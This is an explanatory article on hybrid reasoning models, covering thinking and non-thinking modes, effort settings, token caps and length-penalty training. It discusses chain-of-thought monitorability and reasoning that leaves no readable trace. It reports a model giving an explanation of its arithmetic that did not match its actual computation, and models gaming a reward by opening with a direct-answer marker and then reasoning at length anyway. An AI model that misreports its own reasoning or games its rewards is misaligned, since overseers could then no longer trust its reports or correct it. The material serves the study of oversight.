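# Thinking budgets and direct answers in hybrid reasoning models: how much models work out without visible reasoning

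## What does it mean for a model to answer without thinking?

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can either write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers or answer straight away, using the same learned weights for both. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as "both an ordinary LLM and a reasoning model in one". Alibaba's Qwen3 models have the same two options, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls thinking mode and non-thinking mode.

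The names are a little misleading. A model in non-thinking mode may still reason at length in its answer, and a model that shows the user only a number may have written pages of reasoning first. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how language models produce text.

### Tokens, passes and chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks, and digits or groups of digits. To produce a token, the network runs once from input to output, in what is called a forward pass. Every token of the text so far enters the pass as a list of numbers and goes through a series of layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result at each position. After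 the last layer, the numbers at the last position give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. The model adds that token to the text and uses the whole text as input to the next pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats this loop as the standard case.

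A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer. In the early 2020s, people prompted models to write one. Reasoning models write one without being asked, because their training rewarded correct final answers and long working led to more of them. OpenAI's o1 popularised reasoning models in 2024, and DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a public account of its training method. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. "Thinking" shouldn't be taken literally either. In product documentation, it means text in a separate block before the response. The length of that text depends on settings and, on many current models, on the model's estimate of how hard the request is.

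### Why writing something down helps

Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, at its own position and at earlier ones. If the upper layers compute that 7 + 5 is 12, the lower layers can't use that result in the same pass.

In the formal model from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), each pass can draw on the internal states left by earlier passes as well as on the text, but it reads them layer by layer. A result that first forms in layer 20 at one position is available to later positions only from layer 21 up, so only the remaining layers can build on it. If the model writes the result down, the new token enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can build on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues,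 2025), a position paper by researchers from most of the leading laboratories, describes the chain of thought as the model's working memory, because information has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones.

The gain from writing out steps is provable for some tasks. One example is tracking a ball under five cups through a long series of swaps, where the effect of each swap depends on the ones before it. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a slightly idealised transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) can do every task of this type if it may write a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. A transformer that must answer right after reading the input cannot do so, assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory hold.

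Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested whether a model uses what it has written. They trained a small Qwen model to do long multiplication. It was close to perfect when it wrote out the steps, but without them it began to struggle at three digits times three and failed completely on larger numbers. Removing the words from the written steps and keeping only numbers and symbols did not reduce accuracy. The researchers then changed single numbers partway through the steps. In one case, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 and had written a carry of 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471, the result that follows from the wrong carry, instead of 59451.

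This did not always work. When one of the factors was 1, the model often copied the other number and ignored the altered carry. So a written step can be correct and readable but have no effect on what follows.

### One sum, four ways

The answer to "What is 147 + 255?" is 402. The sum is slightly tricky because the tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. The units, 7 and 5, add up to 12, which carries a 1 into the tens and makes 10. That carries a 1 into the hundreds, so the answer starts with a 4 instead of a 3.

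With thinking on, the model might write in its thinking block that 7 + 5 = 12, carry 1; that 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, carry 1; and that 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. This takes about thirty tokens, with one pass for each, and no pass has to do more than add a few digits and look up a carry in the text. The model then gives the answer, 402, which may be all that the user sees. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, users never get the raw chain of thought. They get a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, an empty field. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens, though it counts them and bills for them. To the user, this looks just like an answer without thinking, but the working exists as text that the company running the model can read.

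A model may not think even when thinking is turned on. Anthropic's models can skip it on simple requests. The UK AI Security Institute warns users of Inspect, its software for testing models, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models may produce no reasoning tokens on easy prompts, even at higher effort settings. A three-digit sum could well be such a prompt. Whether the model thought can be checked only in the technical record that comes with the answer. Anthropic's record contains an empty block if the thinking was hidden and no block if it was skipped, while OpenAI's gives the number of reasoning tokens.

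When a user switches thinking off in Qwen3, the software starts the model's turn with an empty thinking block, which is just an opening marker and a closing marker (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The model has been trained to go straight to its response after such a block, but the response can still begin with 7 + 5 = 12, carry 1, and work through to 402. The passes then do the same work as they would have done in the thinking block, except that the user can read every step. A model's score in non-thinking mode therefore may not measure what it can do without written reasoning. Measuring that requires further precautions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) disabled reasoning and also began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that it would give its answer at once.

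With precautions like these, the model gives a direct answer, with no working in the thinking block or the response. It may still need several passes to write that answer, depending on its vocabulary. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models from 2023 and 2024, write numbers one digit at a time, so they need three passes to answer 147 + 255 with 402. The first pass is the difficult one because it has to produce the hundreds digit, which depends on a carry from the units that no earlier token records. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) examined both models during that pass using probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a given digit from the network's internal numbers. The probes could easily read the hundreds digit, had more trouble with the tens digit, and got the units digit right less than 24% of the time. Their paper, *The Lookahead Limitation*, concludes that these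 models look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 255, that means they can work out that the tens digits add up to 9, but have to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4.

The paper's best evidence comes from sums built to test the theory. The two models did well on the hundreds digit except when the tens digits added up to 9, which is where the theory predicts failure. The paper also cites overall accuracy. The theory predicts 97.4% for the first digit, and without a worked example, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. This match is looser than it looks, because the prediction assumes that all 19 possible sums of two digits are equally common. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the prediction drops to 95%.

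A reader of such an answer sees a 4, a 0 and a 2. The second and third passes can in principle use the 4, because it implies a carry, but the first pass has already made the hard choice of the first digit, rightly or wrongly.

Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, has a single token for every three-digit number. It produces 402 in one pass, so the whole calculation happens before any of the answer appears. Baeumel and colleagues used probes to read all three digits during that pass. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied where in the network such sums happen. They gave the model sums of two or three numbers between 0 and 100, and blocked one part of it after another to see whether it still got the right answer. Llama-3-8B gets 99.4% of the three-number sums right. For these, no information needed to pass between the numbers in the first 15 of the 32 layers. Two layers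 were then enough to bring the numbers together at the last position, where the remaining layers added them. This reduced network reproduced 99.5% of the full model's correct answers. It reproduced only 85% for sums of two numbers, so this is probably an incomplete account of how the model adds 147 + 255.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models that did little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Reasoning models did better at multiplication and division, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

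### Consequential cognition

Consequential cognition is computation that decides what a model answers or does. This is the computation that matters to someone overseeing the model, wherever it takes place. The definition includes actions because models also act by writing tokens, such as a command to run or a call to an outside tool. They can do this without writing out any reasoning first. Some of Anthropic's models let a developer force a tool call, and their response to such a request starts with the call and contains no thinking block.

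A natural way to test whether a step affects the answer is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. The altered carry in the multiplication by 7 passes this test, and steps that nobody wrote down can pass it too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Researchers found an internal representation of Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, although Texas didn't appear in any text. When they replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento.

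The same researchers found a case of the reverse. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two computations side by side, one for the rough size of the result and one for its exact last digit, and combined them into 95. Asked afterwards how it had got there, it described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is perfectly readable, and as far as the researchers could tell it describes a computation that never took place. (They caution that their method captures only a fraction of what goes on inside the model, even for short prompts.)

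Baherwani and colleagues use the term "invisible reasoning" for consequential computation that happens inside a forward pass and leaves no interpretable trace in the output. Strictly speaking, every answer involves some. Even in a long chain of thought, when the model writes 12 after "7 + 5 =", nothing in the text shows how it got 12. This is harmless, but it would be worrying if a model could weigh two plans against each other, or decide to deceive its user, without leaving a trace. So it matters how much decision-making a model can do between one readable token and the next.

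It also matters why a model writes its steps down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks where a model has to reason in text to succeed from tasks where it merely tends to. A current model that writes out the carried 1 when adding 147 and 255 is almost certainly doing so out of habit, and the next round of training could remove that habit. When the writing is necessary, some of the information that decides the outcome has to pass through the text. Even then, they add, people may be unable to understand the text, or the incriminating part may not be in it.

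People who oversee models by reading what they write therefore need to know how much of a model's consequential reasoning leaves no trace in any text someone could read, including hidden thinking, and how fast that amount is growing.

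## Who or what sets how long a hybrid model thinks?

Several people and programs influence how long a model thinks, and therefore how much of its reasoning it puts into text. The company that trained the model determines which settings exist. Developers who build products on it choose among those settings and write standing instructions. Users can often change a setting too, or ask the model to think hard. Given these settings and instructions, the model still determines how it handles each request.

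### Choosing a model

Users of the Claude app choose the model and effort level from a menu next to the send button, which also has a thinking switch for some models. The choice of model takes effect first, because it determines which weights handle the request. It also determines the price of each token, but not how many tokens the model will produce, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding agent.

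Some models tend to produce more tokens than others. Google recommends Gemini 4 Argon for most coding and knowledge work and offers Gemini 4 Carbon for harder jobs. Carbon uses more tokens to explore a problem and check its output, so the same task can cost more, as The News International reported in *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers*. OpenAI's pro mode offers a similar choice without switching models. It makes the chosen model do more work on a request, whatever the effort level.

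Administrators of Enterprise accounts can remove models and effort levels from employees' menus and choose which ones new chats start with, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*.

A router, a program that reads each message and sends it to one of several models, can also make the choice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent some messages to a fast model and others to a model that reasoned first. Users saw a single product, though it contained more than one set of weights. A router is separate from the model that answers, whereas with adaptive thinking the answering model makes the same kind of decision itself.

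### Switching thinking off

Developers reach these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's API has separate settings for thinking and effort. Developers can leave thinking off on the company's older hybrid models, but not on its strongest current ones. The API returns an error if they try it with Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI and Google have moved in the same direction.

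| Model | Default level | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | high | Only the thinking before a response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-5.6 | medium | Yes, with the level "none" |
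| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon | medium | No, the lowest level is "low" |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | high | No, the lowest level is "low" |

Anthropic describes thinking on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as "always on", meaning that developers can't disable it. The model may still answer without thinking.

On Claude Opus 5, a developer can disable thinking at low, medium or high effort, but a request that disables it at either of the two highest levels, xhigh and max, fails. The previous model, Opus 4.8, accepted such requests, so Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns developers to look for them in their code. Raising the effort partway through a conversation doesn't get round the limit, according to *Adaptive thinking*, AWS's guide to using Claude on Amazon's servers. Disabling thinking conflicts with the top two levels because they call for the deepest reasoning, and it removes the usual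 place for that reasoning.

Even where developers can turn thinking off, Anthropic prefers that they lower the effort instead. With thinking off, Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call into its answer as ordinary text. The call never runs, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, and the text stays in the conversation and affects later turns. In the Claude app, users can't turn thinking off for Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, although developers have some way to do so for all three.

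Anthropic has also blocked forced tool calls in Fable 5.1 and several later models. It says that thinking is always on in Fable 5.1 and that a forced call would skip it.

OpenAI uses the effort level "none" rather than a separate switch. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page for programmers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, lists GPT-5.1 as the first model to accept "none", which was also that model's default. GPT-5.6 still accepts it, according to OpenAI's guide to that model, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol all reject it. Google has also been dropping the lowest level from its scale. Several Gemini 3 models have a level called "minimal", but Google's *Gemini thinking* no longer lists it for Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.8 Flash, and Google Cloud rules it out for Gemini 4.

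Whoever runs an open-weight model has more control over how long it thinks. A user of Alibaba's Qwen3 can turn off thinking by adding "/no_think" to a message, as an example in *Reasoning effort*, a page by the hosting company Doubleword, shows. The person running the model can also have the software insert an empty thinking block, which Qwen3 was trained to follow with a direct answer. Since this block is only text, Alibaba can't remove the switch from copies people have already downloaded.

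OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have no such switch and accept only the levels low, medium and high. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro may not have one either. Tinfoil, another hosting company, states that the model always reasons, but Doubleword lists "none" among the supported levels. One of the two may be wrong, or Doubleword's server may accept "none" while the model reasons anyway, which a count of its reasoning tokens would reveal.

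Outside researchers have no official way to prevent Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 from thinking, which limits how well they can measure what these models do without it. The best available approach is to discourage thinking and discard every answer whose record contains thinking tokens. This leaves only the questions the model answered without thinking, which are likely to be the easy ones.

### Setting the effort level

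An effort level is a word that a developer or user sends with a request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the five levels that the company's current models have. At low effort, Claude keeps thinking to a minimum and skips it on simple tasks. At medium, it thinks moderately and may skip thinking on simple questions. At high, it thinks on most requests that benefit from it. At xhigh and max, it thinks more readily and in more depth, and max doesn't limit the length of its thinking.

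Anthropic calls effort soft guidance. The server writes the effort value into the prompt, and training has shaped how the model responds to it. No program counts the thinking tokens and stops the model at a set limit for "medium". Google takes a similar approach. When it introduced thinking levels with Gemini 3, its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* described them as relative guidelines that don't guarantee any number of tokens.

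The same effort level, such as "high", can mean different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic calibrated Sonnet 5.5's levels differently from Sonnet 5's and tells developers to test them again. The default also changed from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a program that never sets the effort level drops one level when its owner upgrades. Levels with the same name are even less comparable between companies.

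According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the effort setting applies to every token in a response, including visible text and tool calls as well as thinking, and it works even with thinking off. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls and tends to act without first explaining its plan. But Anthropic also says that changing the effort doesn't reliably shorten Opus 5's answers and barely affects Fable 5.2's. On these two models, much of effort's effect seems to be on thinking.

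Many requests pass through another company's software on the way to the model, and that software may alter the thinking setting. For example, Docker's tool for building agents lets a developer set the thinking effort with a word for any of several providers. For models on Amazon's Bedrock service, the tool can translate the word into a token count between 1,024 and 32,768. For some other providers, including xAI and Mistral, it ignores the setting, so a developer could ask for maximum thinking and get whatever the model does by default.

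### Capping the tokens

The only strict limit is a cap on total output. Anthropic calls it `max_tokens`, and it covers thinking and the visible response together. OpenAI and Google call their equivalent `max_output_tokens`.

A cap is a poor way to make a model think less, because the model doesn't adjust its thinking to fit. Google says its servers enforce the cutoff without changing how the model allocates its thinking. In one of Anthropic's sample records, 312 of a response's 348 tokens were thinking. A cap of 300 tokens would have stopped that response during the thinking, and the user would have received no answer. OpenAI warns that developers may pay for reasoning that never leads to visible output, and recommends that newcomers leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

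In agent work, the cap applies to each request, not to the whole task. An agent that calls tools sends a new request after each result, so the total for one task can be many times the cap. Anthropic offers a token budget for a whole task, but it is only advisory.

### Asking in words

Developers can also steer thinking in plain language. Most products built on a language model have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. If a model thinks more often than a developer needs, Anthropic suggests adding a passage to this prompt that tells the model to think only when a problem requires several steps of reasoning. The passage ends with "When in doubt, respond directly." Users of the product usually won't know that the instruction is there.

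Adding "Please think hard before responding" to a single message also encourages Claude to think before answering it, while "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages thinking. Software can add these phrases for the user. Anthropic suggests that agent software could attach the first to planning steps and the second to routine confirmations.

A written instruction to think more or less is the least dependable of the controls. Anthropic advises developers to set the effort level first, warns that results can depend on the exact wording, and tells them to measure how often the model thinks with and without the instruction. On Haiku 5.5, the phrase meant to discourage thinking doesn't reliably reduce it.

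Asking for more or less thinking in a message can be cheaper than changing the overall effort level. Servers save money by storing the part of a conversation they have already processed. Changing the effort level can make that stored copy useless, but adding a sentence to the newest message leaves it intact. In an example from Anthropic, a conversation about a novel has 3,546 stored tokens. The second request reuses all of them, but the third lowers the effort from medium to low, and the server has to process the whole text again. Some newer models also let developers change the effort for individual messages without this penalty. With other models, developers can save money by picking one effort level per conversation and letting the model vary its thinking from there.

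### The model's own decision

Given its settings and instructions, Claude decides for each request whether to think before responding, so one conversation can contain turns with and without thinking. Even the max effort level doesn't guarantee a thinking block. In agent work, Claude usually does most of its reasoning right after new input from the user, and may skip it when it only has to process a tool's output. Claude also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

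An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, from the time of Opus 4.8, described Claude as "always" thinking at the xhigh and max levels and "almost always" at high. The current version drops both terms. Newer models may skip thinking more often than older ones, or Anthropic may have corrected a description that was never quite true. Either way, users can no longer rely on the top levels to produce reasoning every time.

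OpenAI's and Google's models also adapt their thinking to the request.

In a standard language model, the first token of a turn begins either the thinking or the response, so the model presumably decides whether to think within the forward pass that produces that token. If so, it decides before it can write out any reasons, and leaves no readable reasoning for the decision.

### How the decision moved from users to models

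In 2024, reasoning models such as o1 were separate products, and people who wanted reasoning picked one from a menu. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined both ways of answering in one model, with a switch for thinking and a token budget that developers set for each request. Google's Gemini 2.5 models had a similar budget, which Google Cloud describes as a soft limit. In August 2025, GPT-5's router began choosing when to use reasoning for ChatGPT's users. Google later replaced budgets with levels in Gemini 3. Anthropic began recommending adaptive thinking with effort levels in 2026 with Opus 4.6, and its API rejected token budgets from Opus 4.7 on, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Effort*. Developers still had to switch adaptive thinking on for Opus 4.8, but it became the default with Opus 5.

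The model now makes two decisions that developers used to make: whether to think about a particular request and how many tokens to use. In the older manual mode, as Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it, the developer sets a token budget for the thinking the model does before its final answer. Now the developer gives a general preference, and the model interprets it case by case. This makes sense for long agent tasks, because some steps need a lot of thought and others need none, and setting a budget for each of several hundred steps would be tedious.

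With the strongest Claude models, developers can no longer prevent thinking or guarantee it. Even at the same effort level and in the same conversation, a model may write out reasoning before one answer but not another. A developer who wants a chain of thought for every decision by Opus 5.5 can raise the effort level and ask for one in the prompt, but then has to check whether each response includes one.

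## How does one model learn both to think and to answer directly?

A hybrid model learns its two ways of answering in post-training, after it has learned to predict text from an enormous number of documents. Developers usually teach it to reason at length before they teach it to answer directly. They use supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own responses and a score determines which of them become more likely.

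### Learning to think

For maths and code, a program can score a response by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. In DeepSeek's recipe for R1, as Raschka explains, the score depended only on the final answer and the format of the response, not on the reasoning. The model still learned to write intermediate steps, notice mistakes and go back, because responses written this way were right more often.

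Many recipes use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, and three of eight are correct, the average is 0.375, so each correct attempt is 0.625 above it and each wrong one 0.375 below. Every token in a correct attempt gets credit, including tokens that contributed nothing. This kind of score doesn't penalise longer answers.

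*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) concludes that reasoning models mostly learn when to use behaviours they already had. In its experiments, a model without reasoning training generated the text, while signals from a reasoning model determined which reasoning behaviour to steer it towards. If the conclusion is right, it is less surprising that one set of weights can hold two modes, since the modes would share most of their skills and differ in what triggers them.

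### How Qwen3 combines the modes

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of post-training for the larger models. In the first, Alibaba collected problems in maths, code, logic and science, and removed those that an older model could solve without a chain of thought. Another reasoning model wrote solutions, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a filtered set of them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition for strong American school students, rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

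In the third stage, thinking mode fusion, Alibaba taught the model to answer directly through supervised training on two sets of examples. For the thinking set, the model from the second stage answered the first stage's questions and Alibaba kept the good responses, so the model practised what it could already do. The non-thinking set covered a wider range of work, including coding, maths, translation, creative writing and role play.

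Alibaba labelled the two sets differently. Messages in the non-thinking set contained "/no_think", and their responses began with an empty thinking block. Messages in the thinking set contained "/think" or no label, which made thinking the default. In longer conversations, Alibaba inserted several labels at random, and the response always followed the most recent one. The labels are only text, but training made the model likely to think after "/think" and to answer directly after "/no_think".

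The fourth stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the labels. In Alibaba's test of conversations with randomly placed labels, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth.

Adding the direct-answer mode may have made the thinking mode slightly worse. Between the end of the second stage and the end of the fourth, the 32B model's thinking-mode score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on a coding benchmark. Alibaba suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

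Fusion also gave Qwen3 the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning. When the model's thinking reaches a token limit set by the user, software stops it and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the answer must come now. Alibaba never trained Qwen3 to answer this way, and attributes the ability to its having learned both to think at length and to answer without thinking.

The smaller Qwen3 models skipped the four stages. They learned from larger models' responses in both modes, and then from the larger models' probabilities for each next token. This took about a tenth of the computing time.

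The order and choice of training examples affect how well a model keeps the two modes separate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several training recipes on small models in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*. With 20,000 examples, a model trained first on thinking and then on both modes wrote 870 tokens per maths problem in non-thinking mode, compared with 2,214 for a model trained on all the examples shuffled together. Using different questions for the two modes also made non-thinking answers shorter, though no recipe separated the modes completely. The researchers suggest that learning to reason interferes with learning to be brief, but they didn't test this explanation.

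Many of the same researchers later tried changing the network itself in *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each layer has two copies of its small network, one for each mode, and the label determines which copy runs. The rest of the model is shared. In non-thinking mode, one of their models got more AIME problems right than a conventionally trained one (44.7% against 35.3%) and wrote half as much. Its responses were still about 4,100 tokens per problem, too long to count as direct answers.

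### Teaching levels of effort

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to link each effort level to a phrase in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low". According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a higher level makes the average chain of thought longer. The card's three-sentence section on this training doesn't describe the examples or the reward.

Supervised training alone can teach a model different levels of thinking effort. The developers of K2-V2, an open model, used gpt-oss-120b to generate training examples at low, medium and high effort, and gave each level its own marker to open the thinking block. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that responses at low and medium effort had fairly consistent lengths, while those at high effort varied widely. The model may therefore have learned to adjust the length of its responses to a problem's difficulty at high effort.

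A model set to low reasoning effort may produce no reasoning tokens. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of social bias in models' answers, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of those responses contained no reasoning tokens, even though gpt-oss has no setting that turns reasoning off.

A label can also change what happens within a single forward pass. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested models on questions about images and video, and read off their answers right after an empty thinking block, before they had written anything. Qwen3.8-27B and models from the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma families were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate when they were prompted to think than when thinking was off. Perhaps non-thinking training teaches a model to have its answer ready at once, or perhaps an empty block after a request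 to think is unfamiliar and makes the model less accurate.

### Putting a price on tokens

Long reasoning is expensive, so many developers include its length in the reward. The simplest version is:

reward = correctness − λ × tokens

Correctness is 1 or 0, and λ (lambda) is the price of one token. Suppose a model gets sums like 147 + 255 right 90% of the time when it answers directly, using 3 tokens, and every time when it first writes 30 tokens of working. Products like 147 × 255 are much harder. The model gets 5% of them right directly, using 5 tokens, and 95% with 100 tokens of working. These invented figures give the following average rewards:

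| Task and response | Correct | Tokens | Reward at λ = 0.001 | Reward at λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, direct | 90% | 3 | 0.897 | 0.885 |
| Sum, with working | 100% | 33 | 0.967 | 0.835 |
| Product, direct | 5% | 5 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Product, with working | 95% | 105 | 0.845 | 0.425 |

At the lower penalty per token, the model does best by writing out its working for both tasks. At the higher penalty, it does better to answer the sum directly, even though it gets one in ten wrong, but it should still write out its working for the product. The best choice for the sum changes at a penalty of about 0.0033 per token, where the total penalty for the 30 extra tokens equals the 10 points of accuracy they add.

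The balance also shifts when the model improves. If its direct answers to sums became 98% accurate, their reward at the lower penalty would be 0.977, which is higher than the reward for writing out the working. The model would then stop writing out the working, even if the developer had not changed the penalty.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, with the higher of these two penalties, λ = 0.005, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. After 50 training steps, its responses had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The paper presents this as a reason why penalising length isn't enough. But by the formula, the average reward on these problems rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so the model had learned what the reward favoured. The length penalty on the original responses averaged 0.39, which is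 large when a correct answer earns only 1.

Choosing a better length penalty doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that a larger penalty shortened responses faster but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Training first removed redundant text, then drifted towards too little thinking. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that penalizing the length of the whole response compressed useful and useless steps alike, and got better results by weighting the penalty step by step.

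*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three alternatives to a flat length penalty. The first cuts off every response at a fixed length during training and rewards only correct answers given before the cutoff, so it doesn't push responses that already fit to become shorter. The second puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and penalises deviations in either direction. The third compares responses to the same question and gives correct ones a bonus if they are among the shorter responses and a penalty if they are among the longer ones, while wrong ones never get a bonus for being short.

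Another option is to make several problems share one token budget, as in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026). Extra reasoning on one problem is then penalized only if it leaves too few tokens to finish another. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, also describes methods that adjust the penalty for extra reasoning during training as the model's accuracy changes.

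### DeepSeek's adjustable price

DeepSeek, a leading open-weight developer, uses length penalties to produce different levels of effort, according to its two main reports of 2026. For DeepSeek-V4, it first trained separate specialist models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning for each of three modes (Non-think, Think High and Think Max) had its own length penalty and its own limit on text length.

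DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists into one model through on-policy distillation. The combined model wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. Think Max, the mode that thinks most, also adds a system prompt instruction to write out the whole deliberation, including rejected hypotheses.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which followed in September, has a scale from 1 to 100 instead. The system prompt states the effort as a number, and during reinforcement learning the number sets the price of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the length term of the reward as:

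length term = −min{C, k(b) × reasoning tokens / L}

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here b is the effort level, b_min is the lowest level used in training, L is a reference length, and C is the maximum length penalty for a response. The penalty rate k(b) starts at k₀ and falls as effort rises, at a speed set by τ. If τ were 25, for example, a reasoning token at effort 50 would be penalized about 7.4 times as much as one at effort 100.

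The model answers each training question several times at each effort level, and DeepSeek compares responses only with others at the same level. A long response at effort 100 is therefore never judged against a short one at effort 25. The model learns to respond to each effort level separately, and at levels between those used in training, its behavior falls in between. The public API offers three settings, "max" (100), "high" (75) and "low" (50), so even the lowest is in the middle of the scale.

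*Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek's results for a wider range of effort settings. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about two and a half times as many tokens.

The length term counts only tokens in the thinking block. On its own, it encourages the model to move its reasoning into the response, where tokens aren't penalized. Other parts of the reward may discourage this.

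### Learning when to think

Penalizing tokens can also teach a model to decide whether to think. Suppose it answers each training question eight times, four directly and four after thinking. With the larger penalty in the table, the direct answers to a sum score above the group's average, so training makes the model more likely to skip thinking on similar questions. On products, the responses with working score higher, so training makes the model more likely to think. After enough questions, the model's first token reflects a learned guess about whether thinking will improve the answer enough to outweigh the penalty.

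This training works only if the model produces both kinds of response. If it always thinks, there are no direct answers to compare with the responses that use thinking. One remedy is to start the thinking block with an ellipsis, which gets such a model to answer directly some of the time.

Several methods also give correct direct answers a higher reward than correct answers after thinking, and models have learned to exploit this. As *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) explains, some training programs classify a response as thinking or non-thinking by its first token alone. A model can therefore open with the marker for a direct answer, reason at length anyway, and get the higher reward. On AIME 2024, an early version of AutoThink averaged 10,845 tokens in responses classified as non-thinking and 11,976 in the others. Judging by the labels alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the model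 had learned to solve competition problems without thinking.

Developers can also prompt the model to choose how much to think. *HRBench* (2026), which compares strategies for switching modes, includes instructions for gpt-oss to assess each problem and choose its own effort level.

### Do length penalties improve direct answers?

If training penalizes tokens as well as wrong answers, a model is rewarded for dropping any step it can omit while still answering correctly. Rewarding correctness alone gives it no such incentive. The model can drop steps by cutting text that never affected the answer or by doing more of the work inside each forward pass. Both shorten the chain of thought, but only the second moves computation that affects the answer out of the visible text, and the length of the text doesn't show which has happened.

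*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, hypothesizes that the second outcome is common even without a length penalty. By the end of training, a model may have learned to reach the answer in a single pass and keep writing a chain of thought it no longer needs. The test is to make the trained model answer immediately and see whether its answers change. For length penalties, the test would instead compare forced direct answers before and after training.

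The published results come close to this test but don't settle the question. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a length penalty shortened or eliminated the chain of thought on simple maths questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The model may have learned to do the steps internally, or it may never have needed them. *TACLer* (2026) trained models in both modes together and suggests that better reasoning in thinking mode carried over into shorter responses without thinking. These responses could still contain written steps, though.

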